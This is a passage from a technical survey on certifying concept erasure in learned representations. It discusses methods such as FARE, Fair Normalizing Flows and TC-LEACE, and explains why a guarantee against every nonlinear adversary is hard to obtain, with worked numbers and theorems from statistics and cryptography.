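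TV also limits an adversary's ordinary accuracy to at most a + (1 − a)·TV, where a is the larger class's share of the data. For gender in the biographies, if TV were 0.1, accuracy could be at most 58.3%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". For a classifier trained on some other task, the share of positive predictions can differ between the classes by at most TV. The fairness literature calls this difference the demographic parity distance.

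Any trained adversary gives a lower bound on TV. For example, a balanced accuracy of 60% on the whole population proves TV is at least 0.2. A certificate needs an upper bound, which training more adversaries can't provide. No finite sample gives a useful upper bound for every encoder, so the methods below all restrict the encoder or assume something about the data.

### Counting people in cells

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) restricts the encoder to a finite number of outputs, called cells. The encoder is a decision tree, and everyone in the same leaf gets the same representation. Training favors splits that separate the task's classes while keeping the sensitive groups mixed. Because there are so few possible outputs, one can estimate the best adversary's accuracy by counting. In each cell, this adversary predicts the group whose members are more likely to fall there.

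Suppose there are two cells and we want 95% confidence. The method needs three samples. Let the training sample contain 5,000 women and 5,000 men, and let a separate validation sample of 3,000 people fall into the cells as follows:

| Cell | Women | Men | Share of the larger group | Upper limit on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 60% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 900 | 1,100 | 55% | 57.6% |

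At face value, 40% of the women and 26.7% of the men are in cell 1. TV is then 0.133, and the best balanced accuracy is 56.7%. To turn this estimate into a certificate, Jovanović and colleagues divide the permitted 5% chance of error among three steps:

1. Class sizes (0.5%). An exact confidence interval for proportions, the Clopper–Pearson interval, shows that women and men each make up at least 48.6% of the population. Balanced accuracy weights each group by 1/(2 × its share), so each weight is at most 1.029.
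2. Cell contents (4%). The same kind of interval gives the upper limits in the last column. Multiplying them by 1.029 limits the adversary's score to 0.654 in cell 1 and 0.593 in cell 2.
3. Cell sizes (0.5%). In a third sample of 3,000 people, let one third fall in cell 1. The average score is then 0.613, and Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.002 in case the sample misjudges the cell sizes.

With 95% confidence, no classifier has a balanced accuracy above 61.5%, so the total variation distance (TV) is at most 0.23. With ten times as many people in every count, the accuracy limit would fall to 58.2%.

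More cells preserve more information about each person, but each cell then contains fewer people and every interval needs a higher confidence level. Jovanović and colleagues measured this tradeoff on US census records from California, where the task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000 and the concept is sex. The observed gap in the table is the demographic parity distance of an income classifier.

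| Setting | Maximum number of cells | Income accuracy | Observed gap | Certified TV | Limit on balanced accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 51.4% |
| Tuned for fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 54.1% |
| Tuned for accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 | 56.9% |
| Tuned for accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 | 65.2% |

They also used nationwide census records, where the larger sample gave tighter certificates, and health records, where the concept is whether a patient is over 60. For one representation of the health records, they certified a TV of at most 0.391, which limits balanced accuracy on age to 69.6%. They then trained 24 more classifiers on that representation, half of them to predict age, and none exceeded the certified limit. An ordinary task classifier had a gap of 0.262, so the true TV probably lies between 0.26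 and 0.39.

The 95% confidence applies to each certificate separately. To keep that confidence, a user who certifies 100 encoders and releases the one with the lowest bound would need to reduce the permitted chance of error for each certificate to 0.05%.

The counting procedure works for any encoder with finitely many outputs. Jovanović and colleagues also tried it with k-means, which groups similar inputs into clusters, but it did much worse than their tree because it ignores the sensitive attribute. They tested only on tables of personal records, but one could extend the method to text by erasing gender from BERT vectors with Obliviator, clustering the results and releasing only the cluster centres. The certificate would be valid, but the loss of information would be severe, because a representation with 200 possible values carries at most 7.6 bits.

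### Encoders with computable densities

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, keep continuous representations. Their encoders are normalizing flows, which are invertible networks built so that the determinant of their derivative is easy to compute. If the density of the inputs in class c is p_c(x), the density of the outputs is

p_c(f_c⁻¹(z)) · |det ∂f_c⁻¹/∂z|

Each class has its own encoder f_c, and training brings the two output densities together. The best adversary guesses the class with the higher density at z, so it can be written down directly, and sampling then estimates how often it is right. About 22,000 samples per class are enough to estimate the total variation distance between the densities to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, whatever the dimension.

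All this requires the true input density of each class. With estimated densities, the true TV can exceed the calculated one by as much as the TV between the estimated and true densities, summed over the two classes. Balunović and colleagues say these errors are often intractable to compute. Their experiments had only estimated densities, so the limits they report are proven for the estimated populations but only tested on the real ones.

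They used five datasets: Adult (census records), Compas (criminal records), Crime (statistics on US communities), Law School, and the same health records as FARE. On Adult, they also attacked three representations learned by adversarial training. The attackers in the second column are the kind used to train the encoder. Those in the third column are larger networks, or networks that first apply simple preprocessing.

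| Method | Accuracy on sex, training attackers | Accuracy on sex, other attackers | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

MaxEnt-ARL appeared to work perfectly until it was tested against a different attacker. Fair Normalizing Flows held attackers below the calculated limit and lowered income-prediction accuracy by less than two points. The loss was much larger on Crime, where reducing TV from 1.00 to 0.23, which limits attackers to 61.5% accuracy, lowered task accuracy from 85% to 69%.

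Balunović and colleagues also had to discard features to make the densities easier to estimate. They kept only seven columns of the Adult dataset, and on the health records, discarding features alone lowered task accuracy from 80.1% to 76.1%. Estimating the density of 768-dimensional BERT vectors would be far harder.

The encoder also needs the concept label of every new input, as QLEACE does. Each f_c is invertible, so anyone who knows the class can recover the input exactly from its output. The protection comes entirely from the overlap between the two output densities.

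### Adding noise

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the encoder's output. The noise blurs the two distributions, so a finite sample can no longer miss important fine detail. An auditor can then estimate both densities from the sample and guess the more likely class. Let r be the length of the longest vector the encoder can produce, divided by σ. With n₀ and n₁ examples in the classes, the expected difference between TV and the auditor's own advantage, P₁(S) − P₀(S), is at most

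2·exp(r²/2)·(1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this bound, but the ratio r matters enormously. With 10,000 examples per class:

| r | Bound on the expected difference | Best accuracy at telling two opposite vectors of maximum length apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 98% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 99.9% |

At r = 3 the bound is useless because it exceeds 1, the largest value TV can take. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 13 million examples per class. At r = 1 the bound is useful, but the noise hides much of the difference between even the most dissimilar inputs. That much noise also gives a cruder certificate that needs no data, because if no two vectors can be told apart with more than 84% accuracy, neither can two classes of vectors.

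On synthetic data and standard fairness benchmarks, Gitiaux and Rangwala found that the noise made their estimated certificates hold for several types of downstream classifier. They did not observe lower task accuracy than with existing methods.

Jovanović and colleagues object that the maximum vector length is intractable to compute for a neural network, and that the bound holds only on average over samples. Rescaling every vector to a fixed length before adding the noise solves the first problem. For the second, Markov's inequality shows that with 95% probability the difference is at most 20 times the bound on its average. But the factor of 20 greatly increases the amount of data needed. At r = 1, even ten million examples per class would leave an uncertainty of 0.04.

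### When the population changes

Each of these certificates applies only to the population that supplied the data. In the two-cell example, if the share of women in cell 1 rises from 40% to 50% while the men stay as they were, TV becomes 0.233, just above the certified 0.230. If all the women fell in cell 1 and all the men in cell 2, a classifier could tell everyone's sex from the cell.

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that only a constant representation avoids this problem. Any classifier that does not always give the same answer must give a positive answer to someone in one group and a negative answer to someone in the other. If the first group contained only people like the first person, and the second only people like the second, the classifier would separate the groups completely.

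Lechner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a representation designed on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, which a bank branch then applies to 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The example is misleading, because TV compares distributions within the groups, so a change in group sizes alone affects only ordinary accuracy, not the certificate. The certificate fails only if the applicants in a group differ from the people in that group who supplied the data. This is fairly likely at a bank branch, where applicants are not a random sample of any population.

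The theorem allows for any change in the population, but real changes may be much smaller. FARE's results became only somewhat worse when Jovanović and colleagues fitted it to Californian records from 2015 and evaluated it on records from 2016. A user with labelled data from the new population can repeat the count without retraining the encoder.

Lechner and colleagues prove a second result that holds even if the population stays the same. It concerns equalised odds, a fairness criterion requiring a classifier to have the same error rates in both groups. If two tasks have different correct answers, then except in trivial cases, no representation can allow accurate classifiers for both tasks while guaranteeing that every classifier satisfies equalised odds on them. A certificate on TV covers demographic parity for all tasks at once, but equalised odds needs a separate certificate because it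 depends on the task's labels.

### When the attacker knows more than Z

A certificate on TV assumes that the attacker sees one erased vector and nothing else. Suppose the concept C and another variable Y are independent fair bits, and the erased vector Z is their exclusive or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. Z is then independent of C, so TV is zero and no attacker who sees only Z can beat 50% accuracy. But anyone who also knows Y can compute C. For biographies, Y could be the person's profession, which an attacker can often look up.

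The extra information can also come from a second release. In the coin-flip example, x₁ and x₂ are each independent of C, so a company could correctly certify each one and give x₁ to one customer and x₂ to another. The two customers could then recover C by multiplying x₁ and x₂.

A similar problem arises when a classifier can combine several vectors from the same person, because its accuracy can then exceed the limit certified for a single vector. Suppose that each erased tweet is a single bit that matches the writer's dialect group 55% of the time, so TV is 0.1. If the bits are independent given the group, a majority vote over 101 tweets by the same writer identifies the group correctly about 84% of the time.

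Protecting C from an attacker who knows Y requires a separate bound on TV for each value of Y. Jovanović and colleagues get these bounds by running their count within each class of the task, which is how they certify equalised odds. On the health records, these certificates became much looser as task accuracy rose.

### Leakage within task classes

Protecting the concept from an attacker who sees only Z can conflict with protecting it from one who also knows the task label. He and colleagues study this conflict in their hospital example, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the task and the chest tube as the concept. They use 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax is present in 88% of the images with a tube but 11% of those without.

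Suppose a certificate limits TV to 0.1, and a detector has the same error rates for patients with and without tubes. Let t be its true positive rate for pneumothorax and f its false positive rate. Its overall positive rate is f + 0.88(t − f) for patients with tubes and f + 0.11(t − f) for those without. The certificate limits the difference, 0.77(t − f), to 0.1, so t − f is at most 0.13 and the detector's balanced accuracy on pneumothorax is at most 56.5%. Under this certificate, any better detector must have different error rates for patients with and without tubes, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can then learn something about the tube from its output.

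He and colleagues prove the exact version. If Z is independent of C, and C is associated with the task label, then anything computed from Z that is informative about the task must depend on C within at least one task class. So even perfect erasure cannot prevent C from leaking within task classes unless it makes the representation useless for the task.

To fix this, they change the target of erasure. TC-LEACE, a task-conditional version of LEACE, removes the directions in which the representation covaries with the concept inside each task class, of which there are at most two when the labels are two-valued. TC-LEACE leaves the association that comes from the diagnosis, because the diagnosis has to be recoverable from any useful representation. Fitting it requires concept and task labels for every training image, but it can then be applied to new images without either label.

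The experiments used embeddings from three image models and divided the data by patient, so the eraser, attacker and test set never shared patients. The table shows AUROC (0.5 is chance) for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. For the second row, the attacker's AUROC was computed within each of the two diagnosis classes and then averaged.

| Prediction | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
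|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis classes | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker can still predict the tube within diagnosis classes with an AUROC of 0.771, so the embeddings reveal more about the tube than the diagnosis does. An auditor who tests only an attacker without the diagnosis might miss this, because that attacker reaches 0.804, while the diagnosis alone reaches 0.886. TC-LEACE leaks about as much within the classes and recovers most of the linear classifier's lost performance.

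Most of the leakage within classes has little to do with the conflict He and colleagues prove. LEACE and TC-LEACE are both linear, and neither stops a neural network from recovering the concept. In a follow-up analysis, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the released embeddings themselves, so that the linear guarantees held exactly on those embeddings. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis then reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two classes after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The linear version of the theorem therefore makes only a small amount of leakage unavoidable here. A nonlinear eraser that achieved independence could leak more or less within the classes, but He and colleagues did not test one.

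Another eraser, which uses each patient's concept label to subtract the difference between the group means, made the concept easier to recover. Within the classes, a neural network's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.14 higher after erasure than on the unedited embeddings.

In a second experiment, on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the leakage within task classes, measured as AUROC above 0.5. TC-LEACE preserved task performance better only when the two attributes were strongly associated, and its average advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

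Certifying protection within task classes would also take more data. Only 170 of the radiographs show a tube without pneumothorax. If about half of them fell into one cell of a FARE encoder, the true share could be nine percentage points higher at 99% confidence. The certificate for patients without pneumothorax would therefore be loose even if the erasure were perfect.

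## What prevents a guarantee against every nonlinear adversary?

The certificates from FARE, Fair Normalizing Flows and added noise all depend on a restricted encoder or an assumption about the data. Most users would rather release an ordinary erased vector, with hundreds of continuous coordinates, and have proof that no classifier can recover the concept from it. There are four obstacles to this. The first two are theorems: finite samples can't provide such a proof, and smooth kernels are nearly insensitive to some patterns. The third is practical, since training may not reach the optimum that an eraser's theory describes. The fourth is that, if certain conjectures from cryptography hold, a concept can be present in a form no efficient attacker can use.

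### Labels that a sample cannot reveal

Suppose 34 coordinates of the erased vector are each independently positive or negative with equal probability. Their signs divide the vectors into 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, equally likely cells. In one kind of population, each person's concept label is a separate fair coin flip, so erasure is perfect. In another, each cell's label is set in advance by a coin flip and shared by everyone in the cell. An attacker who knows every cell's label is always right, so the total variation distance (TV) between the classes is 1.

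In a sample of 10,000 people, the chance that any two share a cell is about 0.3%. If no two do, the labels are 10,000 independent coin flips in both cases, so the samples can't be told apart. A procedure that certifies the first population must therefore certify populations of the second kind almost as often, on average over the possible lists of labels. If it may wrongly certify any given population at most 5% of the time, it can certify a perfectly erased one at most 5.3% of the time.

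A cleverer analysis of the same sample can't avoid this. More data would help once the sample included people who share a cell, which takes roughly √(2³⁴), or 131,000, people. Two people in the same cell always have the same label in the second population but agree only half the time in the first. But a continuous vector can be divided into any number of cells, so for any sample size, there is a population whose pattern the sample is too small to reveal. The pattern doesn't have to depend on tiny differences between vectors either, since here it depends only on the signs of 34 coordinates.

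*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds the same threshold for a related problem, confidence intervals for the average response at given features. Intervals that are valid for every distribution can become narrow if the features take far fewer than n² values, but not if they take far more. FARE's counting works because 50 cells are far fewer than n² for any reasonable sample size n.

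Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies intervals for the probability that a person with a given vector belongs to class 1. The intervals need only contain the true probability 95% of the time, averaged over people, but they must do so for every distribution. For continuous vectors, Barber proves that such an interval must also contain the person's actual label, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. After perfect erasure of a balanced concept, the true probability is 0.5 for everyone and the label is a coin flip. The interval must then contain both 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time, and its average length is at least 0.95 at any sample size. Answering "between 0 and 1" 95% of the time and giving an empty interval otherwise would do equally well without any data.

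Narrower intervals are possible in principle if we assume that the probability changes smoothly with the vector, but they may need an impractical amount of data. Barber notes that if there is a limit on how steeply the probability can change, the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate in d dimensions shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(2+d)). In 768 dimensions, halving the error would take 2⁷⁷⁰ times as many examples. It would still take 69 billion times as many if the vectors lie on a surface of only 34 dimensions, the lowest estimate that Avitan and colleagues give for their sycophancy data.

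### What tests and information estimates can bound

A permutation test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time whatever the distribution, so a rejection is sound evidence of leakage, but a failure to reject is much weaker evidence of no leakage. Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020), in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*, measure dependence by the squared distance between the joint density and the density that independence would imply. They prove that for any valid test and any sample size, there is some distribution with a fixed, substantial amount of dependence that the test rejects hardly more often than it rejects independent data. This result covers a two-valued concept as long as the vector is continuous.

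They also prove that another permutation test, designed for that particular distribution, detects the dependence with a sample whose size depends only on the amount of dependence. The pattern is therefore easy to find for someone who knows to test for it, and an attacker may know something about the eraser that the auditor did not think to test. If the dependence is smooth enough, a single test can have power against all distributions of that kind, and Berrett and colleagues construct one that is optimal in many such cases.

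*BET on Independence* (Zhang, 2016) gives an example with two continuous variables, which could be a one-number representation and a person's age, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At level 1, all the points lie on the two diagonals of the unit square. At each further level, every square splits into four smaller ones, and the points lie on the diagonals of those. The lines have no area, so the total variation distance between the joint distribution and independence is 1 at every level. But as the level rises, the points spread more evenly over the square. At level 4, many kernel tests had no power even with 20,000 examples, although the pattern is clearly visible in a scatterplot.

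This example is less alarming for erasure than a TV of 1 suggests. At level 4, the representation narrows age down to 16 exact values, but these are spread over the whole range, so an attacker guessing the age can do little better than name the average.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on lower bounds for mutual information. If a lower bound must hold with 99% probability for every distribution, its value computed from N samples will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 34 bits for 10,000 samples. The proof resembles the argument about cells, in that a sample without repeats cannot show how many different values the population contains. The theorem does not add a further obstacle to a guarantee against every adversary, which requires a different kind of bound.

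A certificate of erasure needs an upper bound on I(Z;C). For a two-valued concept, an upper bound that is valid for every population must nearly always be close to one bit, even when the true leakage is zero. This follows from the cells, not from the theorem, which limits lower bounds. The theorem doesn't restrict lower bounds on leakage about a two-valued concept, because I(Z;C) cannot exceed one bit, but it does limit claims about what an eraser preserves. Without assumptions, we cannot prove from 10,000 examples that Z retains more than 34 bits about X.

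### Patterns that a smooth kernel barely registers

Erasers trained with HSIC or MMD face this problem even with unlimited data. Suppose the erased representation is a single number x between 0 and 1, with density 1 + sin(2πkx) in one class and 1 − sin(2πkx) in the other. The best attacker guesses the first class wherever the sine is positive. The total variation distance between the classes is the average of |sin(2πkx)|, which is 2/π, or about 0.64. If the classes are equally frequent, this attacker is therefore right 82% of the time for every k.

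Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, list a characteristic kernel for which one can calculate MMD exactly. It treats the interval as a circle and gives a wave with k cycles the weight e^(−k). If we scale the kernel so that every point has similarity 1 to itself, MMD² is 0.92·e^(−k):

| Cycles k | Best attacker's accuracy | MMD² | HSIC |
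|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.0062 | 0.00039 |
| 10 | 82% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 82% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The trace formula gives an average HSIC of about 8 × 10⁻⁶ for 16,384 examples with independent labels. The true HSIC at k = 10 is well below that, so an eraser trained on batches of this size would get almost no training signal to remove the pattern. Yet each of the 20 stripes contains about 820 of these examples, and an attacker can reach 82% accuracy by counting the labels in each stripe.

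The kernel misses the stripes because MMD allows only functions of norm 1, and rapidly changing functions have large norms. At k = 10, the best function of norm 1 varies only between −0.0065 and 0.0065. A function needs a norm of about 154 to score the stripes from −1 to 1. Attackers have no limit on the norm, and a network with about twenty ReLU units can represent the stripes.

An eraser could exploit this weakness to lower HSIC without removing any information. Suppose the data start with k = 1, and the eraser inserts a random digit directly after the decimal point, so that 0.37 might become 0.837. The density now has ten cycles instead of one, and HSIC falls from 0.021 to 0.0000026, but anyone can recover the original data by deleting the extra digit.

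A narrower kernel would easily detect ten cycles but would miss some larger number. With a Gaussian kernel on an ordinary interval, MMD² still tends to zero, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/k², because the classes' means differ by 1/(πk). Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of kernels, clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD if they differ at high enough frequencies. Their MMD is never exactly zero, so the kernel remains characteristic, but a finite sample may not show the difference.

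### The same weakness in high dimension

In high dimensions, a kernel can miss even patterns that don't vary rapidly. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) compares two Gaussian distributions whose means differ by one standard deviation in a single coordinate, then adds coordinates that do not differ. The best possible attacker identifies which distribution a sample came from 69% of the time, however many coordinates are added. But the power of the MMD test fell as the dimension grew, for every bandwidth tested.

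Reddi and colleagues point out that estimating MMD accurately does not guarantee a powerful test, since the true MMD may itself shrink as dimension grows. People had believed that kernel tests cope well with high dimension because the error in estimating MMD does not depend on it. Reddi and colleagues support their argument with simulations and partial mathematical arguments, and leave a full proof to future work.

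Adding 766 unrelated random signs to the vector in the coin-flip example makes the dependence much harder for a kernel test to detect, although the concept is still C = x₁x₂. With a Gaussian kernel and the median heuristic, MMD² is about 0.61/d² in d dimensions. For d = 768, HSIC is 6 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 1/64 for the original four points under the kernel used there. A permutation test with this Gaussian kernel would need roughly 180,000 examples to detect the dependence reliably. An attacker who tries all 294,528 pairs of coordinates needs about 30 labelled examples, because the chance that any wrong pair matches all 30 labels is below 0.03%.

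A concept stored in one coordinate would be much easier for the kernel to detect, since its MMD² shrinks only as 1/d. With the median heuristic, a Gaussian kernel on many independent coordinates therefore measures mostly linear dependence. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports a similar limitation for a test based on distance correlation, which is closely related to HSIC. The test has only trivial power against nonlinear dependence between two high-dimensional vectors if no coordinate of one is correlated with any coordinate of the other.

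Real representations have correlated coordinates, so their effective dimension is lower than 768 and the loss of power is probably smaller. Obliviator also reduces the dimension between rounds, which should help.

### Training may miss the optimum

Even with a perfect measure of dependence, training an eraser can fail because gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss. Suppose an encoder sends one class to one point and the other class to another, six bandwidths away. Merging the points would erase the concept completely. But with a Gaussian kernel, the similarity between them is e^(−18), about 0.00000002, and it hardly changes if they move slightly closer. The slope is therefore almost zero, even though the concept has not been erased at all. Recomputing the bandwidth for every batch avoids this flat region, provided that each gradient step treats the bandwidth as fixed, but it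 does not make the whole problem convex.

The guarantees that Simai and colleagues prove for ideal representations do not extend to training. Nobody has proved that training must fail, and for some data it may succeed completely, but nobody can guarantee this before training the eraser. Poor optimisation is easier to notice than the other obstacles, because a held-out sample can reveal that training stopped while HSIC was still clearly above zero.

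### A concept that is present but unusable

Independence protects even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, which is more than some users need. Suppose a company holds a code that is independent of gender and attaches the person's encrypted gender to it. The combined representation determines gender completely, so I(Z;C) is as large as it can be and perfect erasure has failed. But if the cipher is secure, an attacker with limited computing power and no key can't do noticeably better than guess. The company might want this arrangement, because someone with the key could recover the gender, pass it to the conditional autoencoder's decoder and rebuild the original vector.

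Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the attacker's abilities into account. Let V be the set of classifiers that the attacker can use. V-information is

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

Here H_V(C | Z) is the lowest expected log loss that any classifier in V achieves given Z, and H_V(C) is the lowest without Z. If V contains every classifier, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only the linear classifiers trained by logistic regression, V-information is zero exactly when none of them beats a constant guess on log loss. In the coin-flip example, V-information is zero for linear classifiers and one bit for quadratic ones. In the sine example, mutual information is 0.44 bits for every k, but V-information for linear classifiers shrinks as k grows.

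Processing a vector cannot increase its mutual information with the concept, but it can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. An eraser can make a concept more usable without adding information, as the second step of an Obliviator round can do. An attacker can also process the vectors before classifying them, so protection against V is fragile unless V includes classifiers that begin with such preprocessing.

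*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure to compare representations. It also includes a conditional version, which measures what Z adds for someone who already knows another variable. For erasure, that variable could be the person's profession or diagnosis.

Limiting V also removes the first obstacle, because one can estimate V-information from a sample with a guarantee if V is not too complex. Suppose V consists of linear predictors with bounded weights, judged by squared error, and the vectors and labels have length at most 1. Xu and colleagues' bound implies that 120,000 examples are enough to estimate the V-information to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The V-information cannot exceed 0.5 in this case, so the bound is fairly loose even here.

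Guarantees are harder to obtain against large neural networks. The error bound grows with the complexity of V, and for such networks it can easily exceed the largest possible V-information. Estimating V-information also requires finding the best classifier in V on the sample, which is a convex problem for linear and kernel classifiers but a non-convex one for neural networks. A poorly trained network underestimates the V-information, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound.

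### Why "all efficient classifiers" is hard to prove

Defining V as all classifiers that run in a reasonable time would make a guarantee very hard to prove. Computer scientists usually take "reasonable" to mean polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Proving that no polynomial-time classifier can recover a concept that is still present would settle whether P equals NP, a major open problem in mathematics.

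Suppose that, for each class, an ordinary program can generate erased vectors from random bits. An attacker who receives z could guess its class by comparing how many random inputs make each program produce z, since the class with more of them is more likely. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could estimate both counts accurately, and the attacker would be nearly as good as the best possible one. A proof that every fast attacker fails would therefore prove that P and NP are different.

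Even that would guarantee little for a particular eraser. Polynomial time describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem, but BERT vectors always have 768 coordinates. A user needs to know that an attack takes, say, 2⁸⁰ operations, but the best proven lower bounds on the size of general circuits for explicit functions are only a small multiple of the number of input bits.

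Cryptographers rely on conjectures instead of such proofs. Xu and colleagues mention the main one, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. A cipher's designers can then prove that breaking it would solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. No comparable argument supports Obliviator or the conditional autoencoder, which were not designed around a hard problem. Encryption can also fail if used carelessly. If an eraser applied a fixed public-key cipher to GloVe vectors without adding randomness, an attacker could encrypt every word's vector and look up the matches.

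The failure of neural network attackers is weak evidence of computational security. Let a vector consist of 768 random signs, and let the concept be the product of a secret subset of 384 of them. A guess at the subset that is wrong by one coordinate is uncorrelated with the concept, so gradient descent gets almost no signal that it is close, and a network would probably stay at chance. But the problem reduces to a system of linear equations, which Gaussian elimination solves with slightly more than 768 labelled examples. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, elimination fails, and no efficient method is known. Several proposed ciphers rely on the conjecture that none exists.

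### Do real representations hide concepts this well?

One could object that stripes, secret subsets and ciphers are artificial. Neural networks learn smooth features that later layers can use, so protection against smooth, learnable patterns may be enough. Akbari and colleagues assume in their method that any dependence has a smooth structure. They need this assumption to estimate dependence from a finite sample, but they do not test whether it holds.

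The reply is convincing for representations before erasure. Even linear classifiers could predict gender from the original GloVe vectors, so the concept was hardly hidden. A small encoder trained for a few hundred steps also seems very unlikely to construct a secure cipher by chance.

Evidence that the concept is gone is less convincing after erasure, because training removes the patterns that the loss measures and tends to leave the others. MaxEnt-ARL stopped the kind of attacker used in its training but not other kinds, and some networks could still recover the concept after QLEACE if they trained for long enough. The QLEACE result is the weaker evidence about erasers trained with HSIC, because QLEACE's edits depend on the label.

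The loss also affects whether the concept stays encoded in a form that the kernel misses. Encoding it this way would lower the loss of an ordinary autoencoder with an HSIC penalty by helping reconstruction. It would lower the conditional autoencoder's loss much less, because that decoder is already given the concept. Obliviator's loss rewards dependence on the original vector, but it also measures this dependence with smooth kernels, so a pattern that its penalty misses would add little to the reward.

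In every known erasure failure, a fairly ordinary classifier eventually found the concept. This suggests that leftover information is usually learnable, though not always by the first classifier tried. But it doesn't rule out better-hidden information, because a concept that no ordinary classifier could find would never appear among the known failures.

Some users also need the protection to last. A hospital cannot take back vectors it has released, so its patients need protection even from future attackers with better methods.
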